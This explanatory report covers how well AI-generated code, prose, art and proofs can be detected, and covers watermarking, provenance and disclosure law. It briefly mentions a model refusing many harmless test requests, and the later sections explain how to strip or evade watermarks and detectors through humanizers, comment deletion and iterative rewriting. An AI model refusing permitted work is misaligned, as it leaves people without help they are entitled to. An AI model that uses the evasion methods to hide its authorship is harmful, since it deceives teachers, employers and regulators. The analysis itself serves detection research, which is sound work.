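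One detector, DroidDetect, flagged nearly every line as AI-written. In files altered by the model GPT-OSS-120b, it caught 99.4% of the AI-written lines, excluding trivial ones such as lone brackets, but only 26.6% of the lines it flagged were written by AI.

AIGCode Detector had the best published results, with an F1 of 0.56 on single lines and 0.48 on longer passages. These figures seem to be averages over human and AI code, because some are lower than both the precision and the recall reported with them, which can't happen with a single class. If so, 0.56 is only slightly better than guessing, and it isn't comparable with DroidDetect's scores, which appear to be for AI code alone.

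In AICD Bench, detectors label each piece of code as a whole. On its four-way task, the best detector labelled 39.1% of hybrid code as hybrid, 58.1% as AI and only 2.2% as human. Many of the hybrid programs were human code that a Llama model had rewritten, so "AI" was a defensible label, and flagging them would be correct in a course that bans AI altogether. A company that has to show which parts of a program its staff wrote needs line-by-line detection, which current detectors can't do reliably.

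### What a flag means for one person

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the submissions it flags. If AI wrote 5% of 1,000 student submissions, a detector that catches 80% of AI work and has a false positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 40 of the 50 AI submissions. It would also flag 1% of the 950 human ones, or 9.5 on average. Of the 49.5 flagged submissions, 9.5, or 19%, would have been written by humans.

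That share depends heavily on how common AI work is and on the false positive rate:

| Written by AI | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Innocent among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 5% | 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
| 1% | 1% | 8 | 9.9 | 55% |
| 50% | 1% | 400 | 5 | 1% |

A false positive rate of 1% would be very good by benchmark standards. The best detector on AICD Bench's four-way task labelled 78.1% of AI code as AI, close to the 80% in the example, but it also labelled 7.4% of human code as AI. Among the 1,000 submissions, it would flag about 39 AI ones and 70 human ones, so 64% of the flagged students would be innocent.

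Testing more of a student's work won't correct a detection error caused by the student's coding habits, and those habits don't have to resemble AI's. When Orel and colleagues read the human-written files that every detector had labeled as AI, they found no consistent signs of AI style, only code that was unlike the human code in the detectors' training data.

Detectors can also be wrong when they report high confidence. In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025) gave language models 25 human-written texts about computing, all from before 2020. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 22 of them AI-generated, each with at least 85% reported confidence. Those texts were mostly prose, but Dihan and Muhtasim give a similar warning about code and advise against using their detector as the only basis for a serious decision about someone.

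### Estimating AI's share of a large collection

The detector that wrongly accused 19% of the people it flagged can still measure how much AI work there is. It flagged 4.95% of the submissions. If the detector's error rates are known, they can be removed from the total:

AI's share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of AI work caught − false positive rate)

Here that is (4.95 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or 5%, exactly the right answer. The estimate requires knowing how many wrong flags to expect, but not which flags were wrong. With 100,000 submissions instead of 1,000, chance would typically shift the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

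This makes it feasible to study all of GitHub with a detector that nobody should use to judge a single student. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), by Daniotti and colleagues, applied a classifier to Python functions on GitHub and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of those from contributors in the United States by the end of 2024. Companies can also measure AI's share of their own code. Ji and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generated 25% of its new code in 2024, and Microsoft's figure of 20% to 30% in 2025. All three estimates predate the coding agents of late 2025, so AI's share today is probably much higher.

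More data reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the detector's error rate. If the real false positive rate were 5%, the detector would flag 8.75% of the submissions. Someone who assumed a rate of 1% would put AI's share at 9.8%, almost double the true share, however many submissions they had. Researchers can check the rate on code from before AI tools existed, but it may differ greatly between projects. Ji and colleagues ran DetectCodeGPT on eight repositories as they stood in October 2021, a few months after GitHub previewed Copilot. It flagged 82% of the code in Go-github, a Google project, and 11% of the code in Act, a community project, and nearly all of those flags must have been wrong.

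### Whether detectors age

Dihan and Muhtasim expect their detector to get worse as newer models replace the ones it was built to recognise, unless someone retrains it. A fair test of this would keep the detector, the programming tasks and the instructions the same, and change only the model that writes the code.

Djire's paper argues that detectors have a "half-life", but its experiment wasn't set up to measure one. It used 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven AI tools, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Code Llama. Two detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled nearly everything AI. Their accuracy was 50%, which a detector can get either by guessing or by always giving the same answer when half the programs are human.

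Age probably doesn't explain that failure. The programs came from a dataset published in early 2024, so they were about as old as the detectors. GPT-Sniffer, which was built specifically to recognise ChatGPT's code, failed on ChatGPT's programs too. The AICD results suggest that the detectors failed because they hadn't seen human code like this before.

Djire also asked eight language models to judge the same programs. GPT-5-mini was right between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on which tool had written the AI solutions. Telling the models to examine comments, names and libraries first helped some and hurt others. On the ChatGPT comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 71% to 94%, while GPT-5-mini dropped from 96% to 77%.

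Gemini 3 Flash was right on only 8% of the programs when the AI solutions came from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. To do that badly, it must have separated the human and AI programs almost perfectly but swapped the labels. Perhaps it treated polish as a sign of AI and so labeled the older tool's rougher code as human. If so, a judge that relies on code quality needs to be told which generation of AI to look for.

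Ji and colleagues ran a single detector, DetectCodeGPT, on yearly snapshots of the eight repositories from October 2021 to October 2025, but they didn't know who had written the code. The share it flagged fell in half of the repositories, including Go-github, from 82% to 70%, and the data-processing project Kafka, from 41% to 26%. In Act, it rose from 11% to 22%.

Programmers are very unlikely to have been using less AI. In a 2025 Google survey that Ji and colleagues cite, 90% of nearly 5,000 developers used it at work. Newer AI code may look more human, so that the detector catches less of it. For example, if AI's share of a project doubled from 5% to 10% while the proportion caught halved from 80% to 40%, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 5% of the code both times. Programmers may also have changed how they use AI, by accepting shorter suggestions or editing its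 code more before saving it.

Alternatively, the trend may have little to do with AI. Much of the flagged code was tests, which are often repetitive, and Ji and colleagues think the detector wrongly flags repetitive code as AI-written. If the human-written code in a project became less repetitive, the flagged share would fall. The flagged share also depends heavily on the detector's threshold, and lowering it by 20% made the detector flag more than 90% of the code in every repository.

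The flagged share can even fall because AI is writing more. Suppose DetectCodeGPT flags 82% of the human code in Go-github, as it did in 2021, but only 40% of the AI code there. If AI then wrote 30% of the project, the detector would flag 0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 69%, close to the 70% it flagged in 2025. The 40% and 30% are invented, but the example shows that a detector with so many false positives could produce this trend even if it had not become outdated.

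Choosing between these explanations would require code of known origin. Researchers could have successive models write the same functions for the same project, then run one detector on all the code. None of the code benchmarks described here includes a model from 2026, and none measures how well programmers do on the same code. Testing is further along for prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests five current models as detectors on texts by models released between February and October 2026.

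## Writing, art, conversation and office work

Automated tests can measure part of the quality of code, but people have to judge which version of a poem, a picture or a client's promotional video is better. Researchers can also test whether people or detection software can identify the version AI made. People may prefer the AI's version even when it is easy to identify, or prefer the human version when they can't tell the two apart. Both results can change with the AI's instructions.

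### Conversation

A Turing test measures only whether a judge can tell an AI from a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran one in the three-party form Turing described. An interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and an AI, and after at most five minutes said which was the person. The players were 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, who each played eight rounds, four as interrogator. The median round had eight messages.

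Some of the models had little more to go on than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the person:

| AI | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
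| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | not tested | 23% |

GPT-4.5 with a persona passed by the usual standard, because interrogators couldn't reliably pick out the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, well above chance, so someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 was therefore more convincing than the people it played against, but not indistinguishable from them. Llama's 56% was closer to chance, but it combines 45% among the students with 65% among the online participants.

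The persona mattered more than the choice between the two models. Without it, GPT-4.5 was just as capable, but interrogators usually identified the person. Jones and Bergen had chosen the models and the persona after trying seven models and five prompts, so the 73% is the result for a carefully selected model and persona.

An AI passes as human partly by hiding its ability. Interrogators were among the most accurate when they took a gap in knowledge as a sign of a person. Turing similarly expected perfect arithmetic to give a machine away. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. They did best when they said something bizarre or told the AI to ignore its instructions, but few did.

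Results vary between tests. In an earlier game, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner. They recognised bots 60% of the time, according to *Who are you?* (2026), although those bots also had personas.

More time doesn't necessarily help judges tell a model from a person. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from formal Finnish. The model wrote its own persona from the instructions given to the human players. The researchers added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

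Judges got 17 of the 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and the other three were too unsure to count. That is almost exactly the rate expected by chance, but 36 games is a small sample. If an unsure verdict counts as half right, the data are compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 68%.

The judges' reasons explain some of the failure. When they relied on language, they were wrong more often than right, mostly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Questions about the known limits of language models worked better, though Segersven and Henttonen had only 24 examples. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where people tried to recognise AI-written group discussions, also found no significant overall benefit from longer conversations.

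### Poetry and fiction

Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024) examined both questions using poems. They had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and used the first poems it produced instead of selecting the best. Each of 1,634 participants then read five poems by one of the poets and five imitations. Participants correctly judged whether a person or the AI had written a poem 46.6% of the time.

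Despite the paper's title, that is slightly but clearly below chance. The readers noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it, as the interrogators did with GPT-4.5. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems higher on most qualities, such as rhythm and beauty, but gave lower ratings to poems they believed AI had written. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence from AI. Most of the participants rarely read poetry, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

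*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used much stricter judges. Writers with graduate training in creative writing competed with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of training and a group of college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who had written which.

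The researchers produced the AI passages in two ways. In the first, they gave the model instructions and examples in a prompt. Trained readers strongly preferred the human writers' passages to these, and detectors flagged 97% of the AI passages as AI-made. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a single author's books. Both groups of readers then preferred the AI passages to the human ones, general readers by a wider margin, and detectors flagged only 3% of the AI passages.

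In this case, the AI's writing became both better and harder to tell from human writing, as the original argument about code predicts. But both changes came from training the AI to imitate one particular person, and a 450-word passage gives a judge little evidence.

A 3% flag rate also doesn't prove that the AI passages were indistinguishable from the human ones. Readers preferred the AI passages, so a judge who knew this could do better than chance by always guessing that the more appealing passage was AI.

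### Pictures

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 11,000 people to sort 50 pictures into human art and AI art, and reported the results in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* The median score was 60%. Professional artists averaged 66%, and those among them who hated AI art averaged 68%. The picture participants liked most was AI-made, as were six of their ten favourites.

These scores depend heavily on which pictures Alexander chose. He had planned to use 40, with equal numbers of human and AI works in four broad styles, such as Renaissance and digital art, but he enlarged the set after AI artists sent him exceptionally good submissions. Participants were therefore judging some of the best AI art he could find, and a random AI picture from the internet would probably have been easier to recognise. The human works included some by famous painters, which some participants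 may have known.

Five people scored 98%. Someone with a 60% chance of being right on each picture would do that well about three times in ten billion attempts, so luck can't explain it. Some of the five may have recognised pictures or looked them up, but a few people may also be very good at this. The median doesn't show these high scores. The pictures are two years old, so the median and the best scores may not hold for current image generators.

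### Commercial detectors on prose

The best detectors are far more accurate on prose than any that Orel and colleagues tested on unfamiliar code. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts, including research abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles. Neither product flagged any of these as AI-generated, and both caught every text that the researchers had generated with recent frontier models.

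Zero errors in 200 human texts doesn't establish a false positive rate of zero. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still make no errors on 200 of them about 5% of the time, and a university that used it to check 20,000 essays would accuse about 300 innocent students. The human texts also came from a public benchmark, which the companies may have used to develop their products.

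Admissions essays from before ChatGPT's release avoid the second problem, and nobody could have used ChatGPT to write them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates on such essays for both detectors when only the label "AI" counted. Both detectors also have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly AI-written. Counting "mixed" labels and accepting low-confidence results raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. An institution's rule for what counts as AI use can therefore matter more than which detector it buys.

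The detection products also disagree about real publications more often than the tests suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero flagged only ten of the first group as AI-generated, but it labelled 108 of the second group human. Nobody knows which product was right about those 108, and a journalist and an AI may have written some of them together.

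### Rewritten text and experienced readers

AI text is much harder to detect when someone disguises it with a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to get it past detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) put 2,568 texts through a humanizer called Undetectable AI. On the texts from 2023 to 2025, the average score from Pangram, a detector, fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, where 1 means certainly AI.

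Pangram and GPTZero also agreed less on those texts, with agreement falling from 0.54 to 0.22 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Across all the texts, humanizing raised the average length from 180 words to 229 and made the vocabulary simpler and less varied, so a student who uses a humanizer may escape detection but submit a worse essay.

AI can also rewrite human text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test of two open detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. They caught 91% to 94% of the text that AI had written from scratch, but only 15% to 31% of the human text that AI had rewritten. Whether the unflagged rewrites count as misses depends on the rule, since a school that allows AI to polish grammar might not want them flagged. Ordinary paraphrasing doesn't always help text evade detection, and can make it easier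 for Fast-DetectGPT to catch. The methods that dependably evade detection use a detector's scores to guide the rewriting.

Some people are very good at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks…* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer showed 300 articles to five frequent users. The majority vote of the five was wrong about only one article, even though the set included paraphrased and humanized articles. People who rarely used AI did little better than guessing.

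That seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen, who found that frequent chatbot users were not consistently better interrogators, but the tasks were very different. An article of several hundred words gives an experienced reader many choices of phrase and structure to examine, while a few short messages in slang give almost none. The five readers also had experience using AI to write, and a person can chat with a bot every day without learning what its essays look like.

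### Whether prose from stronger models is harder to detect

AI writing mostly isn't getting harder to tell from human writing, as long as nobody disguises it. Yuan and colleagues found that the newest models' texts were slightly harder for a given set of judges to identify, but that newer judges more than made up for this. The perfect scores in *Synthetic Sources?* also suggest this, because the researchers had generated new texts in case frontier models were harder to catch than the older ones in the benchmark.

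Stronger models may even write less like humans than earlier ones did. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026), from the Physics arXiv Blog, describes research by Clark, Martin and Mahowald, who found that AI text has become more compact and relies more than human text on grammatical constructions that slow readers down. They think this is because developers increasingly train models for mathematics, code and reasoning, where packing in information matters more than being understood. If they are right, the training that makes models more capable also leaves differences that detectors can look for.

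The reverse case fits this explanation. A base model, which has been through only the first phase of training, is usually a worse assistant than the finished product, but *Humanized but Still True?* cites research in which commercial detectors classified base models' text as human. Cao and Vempala's theorem roughly predicts this, since a base model learns only to resemble its training data. The fine-tuned imitations of authors passed for a similar reason.

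Stronger models may be better at disguising their writing as human when someone asks them to. But the evidence that AI prose can go undetected comes from humanizers, fine-tuning and base models, and none of these requires the strongest model available.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects from freelance professionals in fields such as video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work.

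No program can grade a cartoon or a floor plan, so people compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that meet this standard. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, that model scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

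This is very fast progress, but Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professionals. A tie counts as a success, so a second freelancer of equal skill should succeed at least half the time. For example, if 20% of the comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, that freelancer would score 60%. At 41.3%, Fable 5.2 loses more often than it wins or ties, although a client might still choose its version if it is much cheaper.

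The index doesn't test whether clients could recognise AI work. In 2025 they often could have, because many of the failed projects were incomplete or had unusable files. An agent that delivers complete, working files wouldn't have those flaws, but its animations or floor plans may still have a recognisable style. Researchers could test this by showing clients the AI and human versions without labels.

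### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether AI could do its own staff's jobs. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, first tried to automate his job in February, and the AI failed all the tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) then described a larger set of tasks the organisation does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the context they needed and use the tools themselves, and Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it expects of its employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

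Of the two newer models in the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. All six models fell short of the employee standard on every task, which is possible because work can earn most of the marks and still have a fault that would make a manager send it back. Two Claude models did reach the contractor standard when they analysed a data centre.

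The faults Hong describes are mostly failures of judgment. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That makes the other faults harder to fix, since an agent that can't recognize better work has little reason to revise its own.

Epoch AI is one small organisation, and its employees set the tasks and judged the results, so another employer might be easier to satisfy. But grading by people who know the job is probably closer to an employer's decision than automatic benchmark scoring. As with the freelance projects, nobody asked the graders to guess which work came from AI.

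### Mathematics that nobody had done

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

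About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, warns that readers still have to compare the theorem in the code with the one in the paper. In around 38 cases, the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, which doesn't confirm the main result.

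Comparing the quality of AI's work with people's is simple here, because nobody had solved these problems before. It is less clear whether anyone could tell that an AI had found a proof. Suppose a journal had received the paper on Lech's conjecture under an unknown mathematician's name, and the proof had held up. The result alone wouldn't show whether a person or an AI had found the proof, since people have solved older problems. The journal couldn't rule out every human mathematician the way a judge at the AtCoder final could rule out the 12 human finalists. It could compare the proof with the author's earlier work, but a sudden improvement would again be weak evidence.

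The method might not reveal much about whether a human or an AI did the work either. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step in a proof OpenAI's Astra produced in August combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The article attributes the success to "superhuman patience" in combining published work, not to a profound leap. A patient and well-read mathematician could have done the same. A co-author of the 2019 paper called the result creative and elementary.

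Bad writing is a better clue that AI produced a proof, but it won't be useful for long, because another model can fix it on request. Most of the October papers were hard to read even for experts, according to *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Fortnow replied in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that early versions of human proofs are often just as bad. As a student in 1985, he spent many hours decoding the notation in a handwritten manuscript of what became a famous result. He also asked Claude for a more readable version of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and got one.

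Quantity is the strongest sign of AI authorship apart from the label. No mathematician could produce 722 manuscripts across geometry, algebra and computer science and post them on the same day. But this evidence is lost if somebody submits one of the papers elsewhere on its own.

The person or program that wrote up a proof may also be different from the one that found it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents the August results, reports that the model found the arguments and people then prepared the manuscripts with its help. If a mathematician wrote up such an argument without AI help, a perfect prose detector would correctly label the text human, but readers would still not know that AI had found the proof.

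## Establishing authorship when the work does not show it

Nobody can tell from a correct leap-year function whether a person or an AI wrote it, and the same may be true of a proof that a second model has tidied up. Anyone who needs to know has to look for other evidence. An AI company can put a hidden mark in a model's output as the model generates it, programmers can record how they made something, or somebody can watch them make it.

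### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that goes into output during generation and that a detector with the right key can find later. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a method that many researchers have since extended. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. A program puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking number. With a secret key, only the key's holder can compute that number.
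2. The number determines how the program splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the odds of picking a green token over a red one by e^δ.
4. The model picks a token as usual.

Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to write either, it now picks the green one 88% of the time. But if grammar made the red token 99.9% likely, it is still more than 99% likely. The method therefore affects the text mainly where the model has more than one plausible next token.

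To check a text of T tokens, the detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, g. An author who doesn't know the lists should produce about γT of them. The detector then computes how many standard deviations the count is above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. In one of their examples, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, when nine would be expected by chance. In one experiment, 98.4% of the 200-token passages they generated exceeded the threshold, and most of those that didn't were very predictable text. The detector doesn't need the model or the prompt, so checking is fast and takes little compute.

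Repetition can mislead the test, however. If a pair of tokens happens to count as green, a person who uses it 50 times gets 50 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once, which matters for code because programmers repeat themselves so much.

### Why code carries less of it

Suppose a model writes a 200-token function with γ = 0.5. Syntax forces 140 of the tokens, and half of those are green by chance. The model can choose the other 60, and the watermark makes 48 of them green.

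| Tokens | Number | Green | Green by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced by syntax | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Free | 60 | 48 | 30 |
| All | 200 | 118 | 100 |

Counting all the tokens gives z = 18/√50, or about 2.5. Roughly one human-written function in 180 would score that high, so the detector can't safely flag code with that score. Counting only the free tokens gives z = 18/√15, or about 4.6, which a human-written function would reach about once in 600,000. The surplus is 18 green tokens either way, but including the forced tokens adds random variation that makes it harder to detect.

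Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, built this idea into a method called SWEET. It measures the model's uncertainty before each token, then marks and counts only the tokens whose uncertainty is above a threshold. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, SWEET detected 84% of the AI's solutions and the original method detected 40%, both with a false positive rate below 5%. SWEET also damaged the code less. The model solved 33.4% of the problems without a watermark, 32.6% with SWEET and 29.6% with the original method.

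These results are less impressive than they look, because they allow a false positive rate of 5%, more than a thousand times higher than three in 100,000. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, SWEET caught only 38%. The detector also has to run a language model to find which tokens were free, though Lee and colleagues found that a smaller model than the original works well enough.

*SWaRL* (2026) describes other systems that mark code, some by swapping one construct for an equivalent one, such as `x = x + 1` for `x += 1`, and others by training a neural network to insert the mark into finished code. *PromptMark* (2026) gets closed models to write names and comments whose first letters form a pattern, so it needs no access to the model's internals. With all of these methods, a stronger mark is easier to detect but more likely to harm the code, a conflict that *Preserving Structure, Strengthening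 Signals* (2026) identifies as a key remaining challenge.

### Hiding a watermark and removing it

Anthropic's watermark can leave the frequency of each word unchanged, unlike the green-list method. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that it changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. In a simplified version, suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%. The key and the last few words produce a number between 0 and 1, and the model writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.6. Across many sentences it still writes "overcast" 60% of the time, but someone with the key can check whether each choice matches the number.

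Cryptographers have proved that a watermark of this general kind can be undetectable. Under standard assumptions, and if the text contains enough free choices, no practical program without the key can tell marked from unmarked output.

Real watermarks may not meet that standard, but they can still be hard for outsiders to find. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) had Claude models copy strings of digits and then choose one of four fruits. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the most common choice should change with the digits. A published test found no watermark across ten initial set-ups in a model that Anthropic says has one.

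A redesigned test found a shift in Claude Fable 5.1 and none in two models that were presumably not watermarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result did not meet the study's own conditions for a positive finding. Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size with no refusals. That makes a watermark the more likely explanation for Fable's shift, although Desyatirikov also found a shift that large in an unwatermarked model from another company.

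Outsiders therefore depend on the company's own detector. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, only eligible organisations, such as regulators, independent researchers and educational institutions, and some business customers can use it. An open-source maintainer who wants to check a suspicious patch may not qualify.

Removing a watermark is easier than finding it, although Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that editing by hand works poorly. In a text of 1,000 tokens that are all green, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, which still leaves a z-score of about 6.3. But deleting a program's comments doesn't affect how it runs, and *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that doing so greatly weakens existing code watermarks. If half of the 60 free tokens in the 200-token function were in comments, deleting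 them would lower the z-score from 4.6 to about 3.3, below the threshold.

An attacker can also have another language model rewrite the whole program. According to *RoCoMark* (2026), this defeats existing systems that insert the mark with a neural network, because their developers didn't train them on realistic rewrites. Better training may help, but researchers have proved that an attacker can remove any watermark if they can check that the output is still good and can make small random changes that usually keep it good. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the output is still good, and repeats this until the result is close to a random good answer with no trace of the key.

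Code is unusually well suited to this attack because a coding agent can make the changes and the project's tests can do much of the checking. The tests may miss some damage, so a student or contractor who does this risks submitting a worse program, as happens with essays put through a humanizer.

### What finding a mark proves

If a text contains Claude's watermark, Claude was probably involved at some point. The watermark can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited a person's draft, and it doesn't identify the user. Code usually has less of it than prose, but Anthropic says it can still appear in places such as comments.

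Failing to find a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The passage may be too short, someone may have paraphrased it, or another company's model may have written it using a different key. Some older Claude models may not watermark their output reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can skip the watermarking step, unless the developer has trained the pattern into the model. Watermarks are therefore best at identifying AI text from people who aren't trying to hide that they used AI.

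### Records of how the work was made

A provenance record is evidence of how someone made a piece of work, kept alongside the work. The simplest in programming is a label on a commit, a saved change in a repository's history. Some coding agents add a line such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude` by default. The user can turn this off or delete the line, and a person could also add it to code they wrote themselves.

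Suppose AI wrote 60 of a project's last 100 commits, and half of those 60 are labelled as AI-written. AI then wrote 30 of the 70 unlabelled commits, or 43%. Even if every label is accurate, a reader can infer little about the unlabelled commits without knowing how often people leave the label out.

Git, which most software projects use to keep their history, records an author and a date for every commit, but both come from the programmer's own computer and can be false. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the holder of a particular key approved that exact version of the files, possibly without reading them.

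Content credentials apply signatures to pictures and other files. The program that makes a picture computes a short fingerprint of it, adds a statement about where it came from, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, which no longer matches if someone alters the picture or the statement. Anthropic attaches these credentials to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images, using an open standard called C2PA. Content credentials are much harder to forge than a commit label but just as easy to lose, since a screenshot or file conversion can remove them.

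An edit history shows how the work developed over time. A program that a student starts on Monday with a broken loop and fixes on Tuesday looks more like the student's own work than 400 finished lines that appear all at once. But the student may have copied suggestions, mistakes included, from an AI on a phone. An AI agent could also invent a plausible series of drafts. A history is more convincing if a server outside the student's control received each draft as it was written, because the student can't backdate the drafts.

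If a company's tools log every line an agent writes and every change an employee makes to it, the company can show who wrote which parts of a file, which current detectors can't do for mixed authorship. This works because the company wants the record, whereas a contractor who promised to write everything by hand has no reason to keep an honest log of AI use.

Dates alone are sometimes enough. If an independent archive has held a copy of a program since 2019, no current model can have written it.

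### Watching the work being done

Supervision gives the best evidence of what a person can do without AI. In a typical supervised test, the organisers provide the computer, block the internet and set a new problem. The contestant or student has to attend in person, and the organisers need enough staff to watch. Someone can still smuggle in a phone or an earpiece, as chess cheats have done. Remote supervision is weaker, because a webcam may not show a second screen or a friend in the next room.

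The larger limit is time, because an institution can watch someone program for three hours but hardly for three months. A short test also can't establish with certainty who did earlier work, since a student may fail it because of nerves or pass it despite having used AI for the homework.

Questioning the author afterwards takes far less time. A teacher can ask the student to explain a design choice or make a small change to the code on the spot. A student could prepare by studying an AI's program the night before, so good answers don't prove authorship, but they do show that the student understands the code, which is often what the teacher wants to find out.

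### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither of the two best-known disclosure laws requires anyone to mark source code.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from this requirement. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could in principle disagree.

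According to the law firm William Fry, the guidelines exclude code because they treat it as a technical output, unlikely to mislead people the way text can. On its reading, comments inside the code are probably exempt too, but separate documentation is not. An agent that writes a program and a user manual may therefore have to mark only the manual.

Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens and also attach signed metadata to text in formats that can hold it, such as PDF. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts discussed the threshold with major providers because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts. Many small functions would fall below the threshold even if the rule covered code. The human solutions in Lee and colleagues' three main benchmarks averaged 57 tokens.

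Some companies go further than the law requires. Anthropic watermarks the output of supported models everywhere, including in its programming tool Claude Code, so comments in source code may contain the watermark even when the code is exempt.

The Act also places duties on those who use AI professionally, but for published content these cover only deepfakes and text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed. A programmer who submits an AI-written patch doesn't have to label it under Article 50.

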